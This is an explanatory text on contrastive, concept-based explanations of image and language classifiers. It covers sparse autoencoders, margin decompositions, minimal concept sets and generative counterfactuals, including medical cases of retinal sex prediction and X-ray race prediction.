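Every method that rebuilds activations from concepts leaves an error, the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of designs, the error was between 10% and 17% of the variation. Its share of a decision can be different, because in a linear head the error affects the logit margin through the difference between the two classes' weights, and two similar classes may differ mainly in something that the autoencoder omitted.

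SpLiCE, one of the erasers tested in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, first rewrites an image's embedding as a combination of a few named concepts. For VGG19, an image classifier, this rewriting often changed the predicted class before SpLiCE had erased anything, so the researchers stopped using it with that network. Visser and colleagues are also cautious about the exact sizes of their factorisation-based scores, and they check the results by removing concepts from the original activations.

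In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector from the original activations, and over 90% of the vector's size. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same texts as smaller ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) proposes that much of the error consists of linear features that the autoencoder hasn't learned. If so, better autoencoders could recover them, but the half of the error that no linear formula predicts may need a different kind of description.

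### Improved methods

Several groups have tried to make the features more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the ones that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it contained far fewer unstable features and reproduced almost as much of the variation as before. Other methods they describe tie the features to examples in the data or make the autoencoder learn them in a fixed order. The original design, which penalizes feature values, is already very stable, with less than 1% of its features unstable in GPT-2, compared with about 10% for TopK. However, it reproduced 83–86% of the variation, while TopK reproduced 89%.

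These changes make a second run more likely to find the same features, but they do not make those features more likely to be ones the network uses. Doumanoglou and colleagues address this by using the classifier's head to guide the search. Their method finds decoding directions by grouping activations that point in similar directions, and estimates the matching encoding directions at the same time. It favours concepts for which activations that give uncertain concept detections also give uncertain class predictions. On artificial data the method recovered the true pairs of directions, and in real image classifiers its concepts often scored higher for interpretability than those from matrix factorisation.

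A program still has to name the directions afterwards. It compares the parts of each picture where a direction is active with regions that people have labelled, and assigns the label that fits best. It can't name a direction "wing patch" if nobody has labelled wing patches in those pictures.

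## How is the difference between two classes expressed in concepts?

With a linear head, part of the answer is exact. If h stands for the activations and w for the weights of a class, the logit margin, apart from the biases, is

w_fact·h − w_foil·h = u·h, where u = w_fact − w_foil.

The model ranks the fact above the foil exactly when u·h is positive, so the direction u determines the choice between the two classes. However, u does not identify the concepts behind that choice. In the bird classifier, the two activations are patch + snow and snow. If u is (3, −1) for "magpie" against "crow", the margin is 3 × (patch + snow) − snow, or 3 × patch + 2 × snow. Someone who knew only the numbers 3 and −1 could predict every choice between the two birds from the activations without suspecting that snow counts in the magpie's favour.

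### The contrastive direction

Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of the activations that lies along u, by projecting them onto it:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u.

In the earlier example with feathers, a beak and a white patch, the weights were (2, 2, 2) for "magpie" and (2, 2, −1) for "crow", so u is (0, 0, 3). The projection turns the activations (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 1). The activations for feathers and beak become 0 because their weights are the same for both classes. The logits fall from 6 and 3 to 2 and −1, but the margin is still 3.

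In a real network, the projected activations are as hard to read as the original ones. Jacovi and colleagues therefore bring in concepts from outside, intervene on them one at a time, and measure

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) before the intervention − the same fraction afterwards.

Removing the white patch lowers the magpie's share of the two probabilities from 0.95 to 0.5, so δ is 0.45. Removing the feathers doesn't change the share, so δ is 0. The share depends only on the margin, so it is the same with or without the projection. δ can rank concepts for a given foil, or foils for a given concept.

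In their main experiment, Jacovi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Models trained on this task tend to rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, which they define as every content word of the second sentence also appearing in the first. They erased overlap from the activations with iterative null-space projection. For texts that the model had labelled "entailment", δ was 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" and 0.006 when it was "contradiction". Overlap therefore helps to explain why the model chose entailment rather than neutral, but hardly why it chose entailment rather than contradiction. Consistent with this, the model labelled 29% of the texts with overlap "contradiction" and only 6% "neutral".

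A δ near zero is ambiguous, though. If removing a concept lowers the margin from 8 to 5, δ is only 0.006, because the fact still has more than 99% of the two classes' combined probability. A fall of the same size from 3 to 0 gives a δ of 0.45. The model may have given contradiction such a low probability that removing the overlap made little difference to the probabilities.

Words such as "no" are another shortcut. Erasing negation from the last layer gave inconclusive results, perhaps because the concept was no longer detectable there. Two of the researchers therefore added negations to sentences by hand without changing the meaning. These negations favoured "contradiction" over "entailment" (0.195) more than over "neutral" (0.051).

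The largest effect they report is for gender. A second model had to choose among 27 professions for the subject of a short biography, and erasing gender gave a δ of 0.804 for "paralegal" against "attorney". In these data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys are men. The size of δ doesn't show which gender favours which profession, so the researchers compared u with the direction they had found for gender, and "male" pointed towards "attorney". When they masked names and pronouns in the text instead of erasing gender from the activations, the average δ for the same pair was only about 0.105. That figure would be too low if other words still reveal a person's gender, as they may. Null-space projection can also remove a great deal besides the concept, which would make 0.804 too high.

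### Dividing the margin among concepts

Erasing concepts one by one doesn't show how much of the margin they explain together. For that, one can write the activations as a sum of concept vectors v, each multiplied by its strength s in the picture, plus a remainder e that the concepts miss. The margin then splits in the same way:

u·h = s₁(u·v₁) + s₂(u·v₂) + … + u·e.

Each u·v is how much one unit of a concept changes the margin. The table shows this calculation for an invented picture of a magpie, with "crow" as the foil. The last two columns split each contribution into what the concept adds to the magpie logit and what it subtracts from the crow logit.

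| Concept | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution to margin | Added to "magpie" | Taken from "crow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black feathers | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| White patch | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ploughed field | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 3.3 | −2.1 |

Black feathers are the strongest concept in the picture and raise the magpie logit the most, but they raise the crow logit almost as much and so contribute little to the margin. The field in the background favours the crow. If the true margin is 1.6, the three concepts leave 0.4, or a quarter, unexplained. The 0.4 might come from the magpie's long tail, which isn't on the list, or from many small effects. If the remainder had been −1.5, the model would have predicted "crow" even though the listed concepts favoured "magpie".

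The contrastive concept importance of Visser and colleagues is a calculation of this kind for image classifiers. They get the concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, rebuild the activations from them, and compute the margin M from the rebuilt activations. The importance of concept i is

sᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂sᵢ (αs) dα.

This is a standard method called integrated gradients. It starts with all the strengths at zero, raises them together to their actual values, and adds up how the margin responds to each along the way. If the head is linear, the response is constant, so each concept's contribution is its strength times its effect, as in the table. A nonlinear head is harder because concepts can have joint effects, which integrated gradients divides by convention. For example, if the margin were the product of two strengths, 2 and 1, each concept would receive 1 of the total of 2, although neither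 has any effect without the other. Visser and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using the layer just before the logits.

They chose this method over CRAFT's because CRAFT's scores are never negative and so can't show that a concept favours the foil. Their main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar hounds that their ResNet50 network often confuses. They extracted ten concepts from pictures of beagles. Concept 9 matters a good deal to "beagle" in general but much less to the choice between the two breeds. Concept 2 matters more to that choice than to "beagle" in general, and it favours the foxhound, which an ordinary list of what is important for "beagle" would not show.

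Splitting the scores between the two logits suggests why the network confuses these breeds. Several important concepts raise both logits, so their effects partly cancel in the difference, as with the black feathers in the table. The network confuses the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback less often. When the ridgeback is the foil, more of the ten concepts raise the beagle logit and either barely affect the ridgeback logit or slightly lower it.

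All ten concepts come from pictures of beagles, so the list can't include a feature that only foxhounds have. Answering "why a foxhound rather than a beagle?" would normally require a different list. This is one reason Visser and colleagues suggest trying a list shared by all classes, for instance one from a sparse autoencoder.

### Tests of contrastive concepts

If the scores are right, removing the highest-ranked concepts should move the margin in the predicted direction. Visser and colleagues tested this on 202 pairs of classes by removing two concepts at a time from the original activations. Removing concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking moved the margin more than removing those chosen by a random ranking. It also had more effect than choosing them by ordinary importance, but mainly for concepts that favour the foil. A concept that strongly favours beagles over foxhounds usually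 matters to "beagle" anyway, so an ordinary ranking is likely to find it too. The ordinary ranking has no way to pick out the concepts that favour the foxhound.

The test is lenient because the scores come from the same margin that it measures. But it does show that the order and signs of the scores hold despite errors in reconstructing the activations.

In a harder test, Visser and colleagues checked whether the top two concepts affect only the contrast in question. They removed the concepts and compared the change in the beagle–foxhound margin with the change in a broader one, such as "dog" against everything that isn't a dog. Their specificity score is the first change divided by the sum of both. If the narrow margin moved by 1 and the broad one by 3, the score would be 0.25. The score for the beagle and the foxhound was low at the level of "dog", so the concepts that best separate the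 two hounds also provide much of the evidence that the animal is a dog. Across 12 starting classes, the score tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the fact. Ten concepts per class may therefore be too coarse for the similar pairs that people most want explained.

Herdt and Otero Baguer had the same difficulty with the Alaskan Malamute and the Siberian Husky. When they explained each class separately, the sample crops for the two breeds looked almost the same. When they joined the Malamute crops into one image, the network gave "Malamute" a probability of only 0.14 and ranked "Eskimo dog" first. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two breeds, and extracted concepts from the activations that lay furthest on the Malamute side. The new crops raised the probability of "Malamute" to 0.50.

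Their linear classifier serves the same purpose as u in a middle layer, where the network has no single pair of weight vectors to subtract. It learns what distinguishes the two sets of activations, but the rest of the network may not use that difference. To check, they shifted activations along the learned direction towards the other class. This raised that class's average probability from almost 0 to 0.34 in an ordinary ResNet50, and to 0.64 in a version trained to resist adversarial attacks. The network therefore responds to this direction, but far from reliably.

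Subtracting what two classes share also helps people who see only heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that matter to a class. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) asked participants to match two heatmaps to the names of two classes that a network had difficulty distinguishing. Postgraduates from a machine learning course were right 45% of the time with separate heatmaps, no better than guessing, and 83% of the time with contrastive ones, which show one class's map minus the other's. First-year undergraduates were right 40% of the time with separate heatmaps and 75% with contrastive ones.

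The benefit of a contrastive explanation depends on choosing a foil close to the fact. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, computed contrastive heatmaps for a picture of a bull mastiff with each of 999 other classes as the foil. Most of the maps were alike, because the dog's face separates it from a golf ball and from a minibus equally well. When the foil was the boxer, a similar breed, the map highlighted the snout.

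The highlighted snout, like the pixels that separated a ladybug from a leaf beetle, shows where the difference is but not what it is. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) raises a related problem with earlier contrastive methods, which mostly identify plain features instead of concepts that people can understand.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Contributions to a margin don't directly show which concepts the decision could have done without. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* addresses this by applying the logicians' two kinds of explanation, AXps and CXps, to concepts:

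- A concept-based abductive explanation, or ConAXp, is a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the class as long as they stay, whichever of the other concepts one erases.
- A concept-based contrastive explanation, or ConCXp, is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the class while all the others stay.

The invented magpie example shows how these differ from contributions. If the classifier has only two classes, magpie and crow, and erasing a concept removes exactly its contribution, the unexplained 0.4 always remains.

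| Concepts kept | Margin | Class |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.6 | Magpie |
| White patch and field | 1.4 | Magpie |
| Black feathers and field | 0.1 | Magpie |
| Field | −0.1 | Crow |
| None | 0.4 | Magpie |

The table omits the three combinations without the field, which also give "magpie". The class changes only when both the feathers and the patch are erased and the field is kept, so the only ConCXp is {black feathers, white patch}. Keeping either the feathers or the patch is enough to prevent the change, so the ConAXps are {black feathers} and {white patch}. These sets make the feathers look as important as the patch, although the feathers contribute 0.2 to the margin and the patch contributes 1.5. Lipton's difference condition would almost exclude the feathers, since they support "crow" nearly as well as "magpie". They appear in the sets because erasing the patch leaves a margin of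 only 0.1, which is small enough for almost anything to change the decision.

Like other formal contrastive explanations, a ConCXp doesn't name a foil.

### The monotonicity assumption

Three concepts give eight combinations to check, but the vocabularies in the experiments had 150 to 300 concepts, too many for any computer to try every combination. The researchers therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the model still gives the original class after some concepts have been erased, restoring one of them never changes that class. A program can then test whether a set is sufficient by erasing all the other concepts and running the head once.

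The magpie picture violates this assumption, because its class is "magpie" with no concepts left and changes to "crow" when the field is restored. The shortcut would find that the empty set is sufficient, as though the decision needed no concepts. The experiments used only images whose class changed when the whole vocabulary was erased, so they would not have included this picture. Concepts that favour the foil can break monotonicity, and contrastive questions are often about such concepts.

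To see how often the assumption holds, the researchers took the most common ConAXps, erased all the other concepts, and restored up to ten at random, one after another. The classifier still predicted the original class in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and the type of image. A reported ConAXp therefore probably holds for many combinations of the other concepts, but it doesn't guarantee the class.

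ConCXps are on firmer ground. If erasing only part of a set already changed the class, that part would be a smaller ConCXp or contain one, so the whole set would not be minimal. For a set that really is minimal, erasing all of it at once is therefore the only case that matters, with or without monotonicity. Finding minimal sets can still go wrong, depending on which of three programs does the search:

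- NaiveEnum tries every single concept, then every pair, and skips any pair that contains an explanation it has already found. The researchers stopped it at pairs.
- XpEnum uses the rule that every ConAXp shares a member with every ConCXp. It picks a set that overlaps all the ConCXps found so far and erases everything else. If the class survives, it shrinks the set to a ConAXp by dropping one concept at a time. If not, it shrinks the erased set to a ConCXp in the same way.
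- XpSatEnum collects the explanations found for any image in a group and tests each of them on all the other images.

Dropping one concept at a time is safe only if the head is monotonic. Suppose that erasing A changes the class, erasing A with either B or C doesn't, and erasing all three does. A program that starts from all three may be unable to drop any of them, and report {A, B, C} although {A} is enough. NaiveEnum can't make this mistake, because it tries the smaller sets first.

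### How many minimal sets does one image have?

The researchers tested CLIP and two ordinary image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. They looked at groups of images that a model had treated alike, such as cars it recognised or lakes it mistook for pasture. Most images had many minimal sets, and the number depended heavily on how the researchers erased concepts and searched for sets. The table gives the average number of ConCXps found per image for cars that ResNet18 recognised. Ortho, the researchers' own eraser, leaves the scores of the other listed concepts unchanged.

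| Search | Ortho | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveEnum (at most two concepts) | 3.5 | 10.4 | 258.6 |
| XpEnum | 8.0 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| XpSatEnum | 1,601.7 | 56.2 | 167.3 |

ConAXps could be even more numerous. For lakes that VGG19 had mistaken for pasture, XpSatEnum with Ortho found an average of 10,234 per image. With LEACE, however, the searches found almost no ConAXps for any model. LEACE needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts, so XpEnum usually reached its ten-hour limit before finding any, and two concepts were rarely enough for NaiveEnum to find one. The figures therefore include only the ConAXps that each search found within its limits.

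Overlapping concepts are likely to produce many explanations. Suppose ten concepts support a class equally, and the class is still predicted as long as any five remain. Every choice of five is then a ConAXp, which makes 252, and every choice of six is a ConCXp, which makes 210. All 462 sets follow from the rule that any five concepts are enough. The vocabulary for cars overlapped considerably and included "taxi", "van", "wagon" and "Civic".

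In the top row of the table, erasing one or two concepts changed the class in about 259 ways with LEACE, but in only three or four with Ortho. The most common ConCXp with LEACE was "Civic" alone, which was enough for 88% of the cars. With Ortho, it had six concepts, including "drive", "animal" and "farm", and applied to only 19%. LEACE removes everything that varies linearly with a concept, so erasing "Civic" probably also removes much of "taxi" and "van", which Ortho is designed to keep. An explanation of why the model classifies an image as a car could therefore consist of one concept or six, depending on the eraser.

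### Coverage and plausibility

Each image has thousands of sets, too many to read, so the researchers looked for sets that recur. They split each group of images at random into two halves and compared the most common explanations, up to five from each. In most cases the two halves largely agreed. They also counted how many explanations were needed for every image in a group to have at least one. For each of the four groups they discuss in detail, five or fewer were enough with at least one of the erasers, and the next best combinations needed no more than ten. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones.

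This makes the method practical for an analyst studying a type of decision, because a few short sets can stand in for thousands. But wide coverage is not evidence that the names are right. For satellite images that ResNet18 had correctly labelled as annual crops, erasing either "brown" or "tennis" with Ortho changed the class every time. Brown is a plausible colour for a field, but "tennis" may correspond to flat rectangles, or to something else that the map between the classifier and CLIP has attached to the word. The most common explanations for the same kind of image in CLIP included "fairy" and "coal".

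The researchers asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each class. The explanations were more often plausible than not, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. VGG19 had the lowest share of plausible explanations. The researchers think this may be because the map has to compress VGG19's 4,096 activations into CLIP's 512, though it could also mean that VGG19 relies more on accidental cues.

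Some sets include a concept with a negative score, meaning that the activations point away from it. For deer, one common ConCXp combined a positive "rack" with a negative "industrial". The researchers suggest that the model distinguishes antlers from storage shelves. This may fit CLIP, which learned from captions and might well have to separate the two senses of the English word "rack", but a classifier trained only on pictures would not encounter this ambiguity.

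### Erasing a concept and painting it out

A ConCXp may not predict how a model will classify an edited picture. Even if erasing "sea" and "freight" stops a model from recognising a ship, the model may still recognise a ship pictured without them. In a test, an image generator replaced the sea under ships with a white background, dirt or grass, removed their freight, and made similar edits to pictures of deer, cars and frogs. The models gave 96% of the edited pictures their original class.

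The picture edits did not work as predicted because "sea" and the other removed concepts still had positive scores in the activations. The researchers conclude that the rest of the picture may activate such concepts, so that a ship on grass still activates "sea". The direction named "sea" may also partly represent ships, which would produce the same scores. Either way, the ConCXp correctly described the effect of editing the activations but was a poor predictor of the effect of editing the picture.

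## Can a difference be shown when nobody has a name for it?

Someone who notices the sea under a ship can ask an image generator to replace it with grass, but nobody can ask for such a change if the classifier relies on something people don't notice. This seems to happen in medicine, where some classifiers separate classes that specialists can't tell apart. Experts then can't list the concepts to test, so the answer to "why this class rather than that one?" may have to be a pair of pictures.

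### Sex in the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from such photographs whether the patient was a man or a woman. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning that given a random photograph of a man's retina and a random one of a woman's, it would give the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, ophthalmologists do no better than guessing.

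Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, got a similar result without writing any code. They gave 173,819 photographs to a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically, and the resulting network had an AUC of 0.93. It correctly identified the sex in 86.5% of new photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of photographs from a London eye hospital, where more of the patients had eye disease.

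In the hospital photographs, the network correctly classified 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the small central area that provides the sharpest vision, but only 69.4% of those with a diseased one. The fovea may therefore carry some of the information the network used, although the diseased eyes also looked less like the mostly healthy eyes in the training data. Heatmaps highlighted the optic nerve and the large blood vessels as well.

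People can name some differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas have higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc, and one artery closer to the fovea. A formula based on measurements of this kind reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. The formula came from only 111 photographs, and the populations were different, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is not a reliable measure of the differences nobody can name. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021), a network trained on a mixed group of eye patients reached an AUC of only 0.80.

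### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue by trying to predict race from one possible cue at a time and by removing information from the X-rays.

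| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays without bone density (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray was almost as useful as the whole. Some information survived even when the researchers shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. Networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, in which people could not recognise any anatomy. Covering the areas that heatmaps highlighted reduced the AUC, but never below 0.67.

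Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any specific cue that explained the results. Their tests show that none of the measured properties is enough by itself, but the network might still use them. The researchers accept that a combination of these and other properties could be partly responsible.

Later work has looked more closely at how hospitals take X-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, ignored the anatomy and investigated whether counts of pixels at each grey level reveal race. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, attribute the predictions to confounders, which are other properties that happen to differ between the groups. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an image is taken affects AI recognition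 of race, and that correcting for this makes underdiagnosis less unequal. Gichoya and colleagues had thought such an influence unlikely in two of their collections, in which all patients went through the same process at the same place. But one hospital can X-ray some patients in bed and others standing up.

### Making the difference visible

An image generator can show a change without anyone having to describe it first. The usual procedure has four steps:

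1. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its latent code.
2. A program moves the code a short distance in some direction.
3. A decoder turns the new code into a picture, which goes through the classifier. If the class hasn't changed, the program moves the code further.
4. A person compares the new picture with the old one.

The original picture should also go through the encoder and decoder. Otherwise, any detail the decoder can't reproduce will look like part of the explanation.

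Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried a simple version on chest X-rays. They trained a probe to find the direction for "enlarged heart" in an autoencoder's latent codes, moved each code in both directions along it, decoded the two results, and subtracted one picture from the other. They scored the overlap between the highlighted region and a doctor's box around the problem as a fraction of the total area the two covered. Their best score for enlarged hearts was 0.36, compared with 0.29 for an older method that follows a classifier's gradient. For small nodules, both methods scored below 0.01. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder loses small details, which would prevent the decoded pictures from showing changes in them.

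The directions came from the labels and the autoencoder, without a classifier. The pictures therefore show how enlarged hearts differ from other hearts, but a particular classifier may respond to something else.

StylEx, an earlier method from Google, connects the generator to the classifier. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied it to eye photographs and chest X-rays in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. The generator in StylEx is StyleGAN2, which is trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. StyleGAN2 has internal numbers that each tend to control one visible property. During training, StylEx also requires the rebuilt picture to produce activations and outputs in the classifier similar to those from the original, so the generator has to learn to draw whatever the classifier uses.

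To find the important properties, a program raises and lowers each number in turn and records the change in the class probability. It keeps the numbers that change the probability by more than 0.15 in the largest share of pictures, and discards those that raise it in some pictures and lower it in others. All eight of Lang and colleagues' tasks had two classes, so each had only one possible foil.

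Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, say StylEx's main drawbacks are that it needs a generator trained for each classifier and people to name the results. Many newer methods use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes their resolution and quality as significantly better. Havaei, in *PRISM*, describes a diffusion model that takes instructions in words and can show what a patient's X-ray would look like without a given disease. This is convenient when the difference has a name, but it can't help someone who doesn't know what to ask for.

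### Steering through the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that most generators use a separate encoder, which may organise pictures differently from the classifier. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the classifier's own activations instead. If z stands for the activations, u for the fact's weights minus the foil's, and M for the logit margin, the new activations are

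z(k) = z − 2k × M/(u·u) × u.

At k = ½ the two classes tie, and at k = 1 the margin is −M because the activations have been reflected across the boundary between the classes. In the earlier magpie example, the activations were (1, 1, 1), u was (0, 0, 3), and the margin was 3. The formula gives (1, 1, 0) at the tie, so the white patch disappears while the feathers and beak stay the same. At k = 1 it gives (1, 1, −1). The decoder must still produce an image from these activations, although no real bird has a negative amount of white patch.

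Chowdhury and colleagues want a counterfactual to be, among other things, valid (it gets the foil's class), realistic (it looks like a real photograph) and sparse (it changes few features). These aims can conflict. When the researchers trained the decoder to keep the new picture close to the original, it learned to produce adversarial examples. They instead required relative distances between pictures to match those between their activations. For example, if the new activations are halfway between those of the original and those of a real member of the foil, the new picture should also be about halfway between the two pictures. On four image datasets, Mirror-CFE's pictures got the intended class more reliably than those from competing methods, and still resembled the originals.

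### Changing one feature at a time

Editing a picture straight towards the foil can change many properties together. If most blond people in a collection of portraits are women who wear make-up, an edit towards the class "blond" may also make the person look more feminine and add make-up. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) therefore edit one feature at a time. A diffusion model generates pictures from the activations of a large pretrained network, and the features can come from a sparse autoencoder. Each edit stays within the range of values found in real pictures, which avoids impossible values such as minus one white patch. Because an edit takes one calculation instead of a search, the method is up to 2,000 times faster than its best competitors.

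In one test, the classifier had to distinguish railway freight cars from passenger cars. The dominant feature in these pictures was "trains", which can't explain the choice because both classes have it. Bender and colleagues instead ranked 6,144 features by how often editing them changed the classifier's output. The top features concerned the body of the car, but "tracks" and graffiti came next.

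The edited pictures also showed that names assigned to the features by another program were inaccurate. The features called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car. "Tracks" represented a central view down a track that runs into the distance, rather than rails in general.

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to edit microscope images of tissue. These images are too large for a generator to draw at once, so the method edits small tiles and blends each into its neighbours. It selects a feature associated with the target class and applies it first to the tiles that carry the most weight in the classifier's decision. The table shows the effect on whole slides.

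| Requested change | Tiles edited | Probability of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | 1% | Over 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | 6% | Near 1 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | 25% | Near 1 |
| Breast or lung, normal to tumour | 25% | About 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, with HPV to without | 50% | Near 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, without HPV to with | 100% | About 0.7 |

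The counterfactuals are usually valid, though the last row shows that some changes are much harder to produce than others. To test realism, Qin and colleagues asked six pathologists to judge 30 cases without knowing which method had made each picture. In 55 of 60 judgements, the pathologists rated SCALE's picture more plausible than both alternatives. The alternatives were made by simpler ways of editing the same tissue, so this result doesn't show that SCALE's pictures would pass as real. In 58 of 60 judgements, they also thought the edited picture fitted the target class better than the original did.

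Sparsity is harder to judge from these results, because the share of edited tiles measures the edited area rather than the number of properties that changed. Changing a single feature often caused unwanted changes or visible flaws, so SCALE moves each tile towards a typical example of the feature. This makes the tissue more realistic, but a typical example has many properties. In an edit from normal tissue to tumour, the glands become disorganised, the openings inside them shrink and the cells grow more densely. We can't tell from the new prediction which of these changes affected it.

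### Asking experts what changed

Lang and colleagues interpreted their generated pictures by showing each change to a panel that included a medical specialist, engineers and social scientists. The specialist named the visible difference, and the panel suggested why it might help the classifier.

| Prediction | What changed in the picture | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | A known sign |
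| Low haemoglobin | Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye | A known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Women are more likely to have both |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid edges | Possibly changes in the glands |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Possibly short-sightedness or pigmentation |
| Black race | More conspicuous bones | Possibly differences in bone density, with no established cause |

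The panel named part of the cue in both cases that had puzzled specialists. The result for sex was the opposite of what earlier research had suggested, so the panel suspected something peculiar to the data. Another cue for race was the position of the collarbones, which sit higher in X-rays taken in bed. High collarbones made the classifier less likely to predict "Black". The panel had expected the reverse, because Black patients are more often in hospital, but in the training data White patients were overrepresented among the X-rays taken in bed.

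These names are hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues warn that they don't establish causes. The warning applies mainly to what causes the differences between patients. Editing the picture and observing the output is an intervention on the classifier, so it can show that the classifier responds to eyeliner, but not why eyeliner goes with low haemoglobin.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, made the naming step more systematic. They studied five programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. For each photograph, a generator made one version that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing how the program had classified each version. For each pair, they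 said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They examined thousands of pictures in total.

Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for all five programs and appeared in most pairs. The programs almost always treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was a program tested on magnified images, which were not in its training data. Some programs also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which probably have nothing to do with the disease.

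The frequency of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the frequency depends on how many photographs the property is relevant to, what the generator tends to produce and what dermatologists notice. A faint change might strongly affect the classifier's output but rarely appear on the list.

### If nobody can say what changed

Lang and colleagues' results suggest that a cue can seem nameless for two reasons. Ophthalmologists already had a name for the vessels behind the retina, but they didn't know that a classifier used them to tell men from women. Once a generator had exaggerated the difference, a specialist could describe it. Other differences might have no name at all, or consist of many shifts too small for anyone to see. The X-ray results could be an example, since the information about race is spread over the whole image and remains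 when the anatomy is unrecognisable.

Suppose a classifier puts two retina photographs in different classes, and experts can see that the photographs differ but can't say how. The researchers might still know that raising the generator's 57th number makes "male" more probable in nearly every photograph. This is the kind of generalisation Woodward asks for, because it describes an intervention and covers many cases. It is true or false whether or not the 57th number has a name, though it satisfies the mechanism claim no better than a named property would.

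Edited pairs of photographs can show a difference without giving people a vocabulary for it. A doctor looking at a new photograph can't tell whether the 57th number in its encoding is high, so she can't predict the classifier's output. She also can't judge whether the number reflects the eye, the camera or the patient's make-up. A name would help with both problems, but practice might too. If people studied many edited pairs and could then sort real photographs as the classifier does, they would have learned to recognise the difference without being able to describe it. If experts still couldn't sort them, they would have learned only that the generator can change the classifier's output.

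### The generator's habits

The main objection to all these methods is that the pictures may reflect the generator more than the classifier. Running the pictures through the classifier isn't enough to rule this out. If an edited eye has thicker eyeliner and the classifier now predicts low haemoglobin, the eyeliner may be responsible, but the generator may also have made the eye look more feminine in other ways. In Lang and colleagues' data, the eyeliner change did raise the predicted probability that the patient was a woman.

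DeGrave and colleagues compare a benign and a malignant version of each picture, which cancels out some of the generator's artifacts. If the generator smooths the skin in every picture, both versions will have smoother skin, so the smoothing won't appear as a difference between them. The researchers also changed the training so that the generator would alter only properties that affect the classifier, because an earlier generator had altered irrelevant ones too. But pairing can't remove an artifact that differs between the classes. If most melanomas in the generator's training images were on freckled skin, it may add freckles only to the malignant versions.

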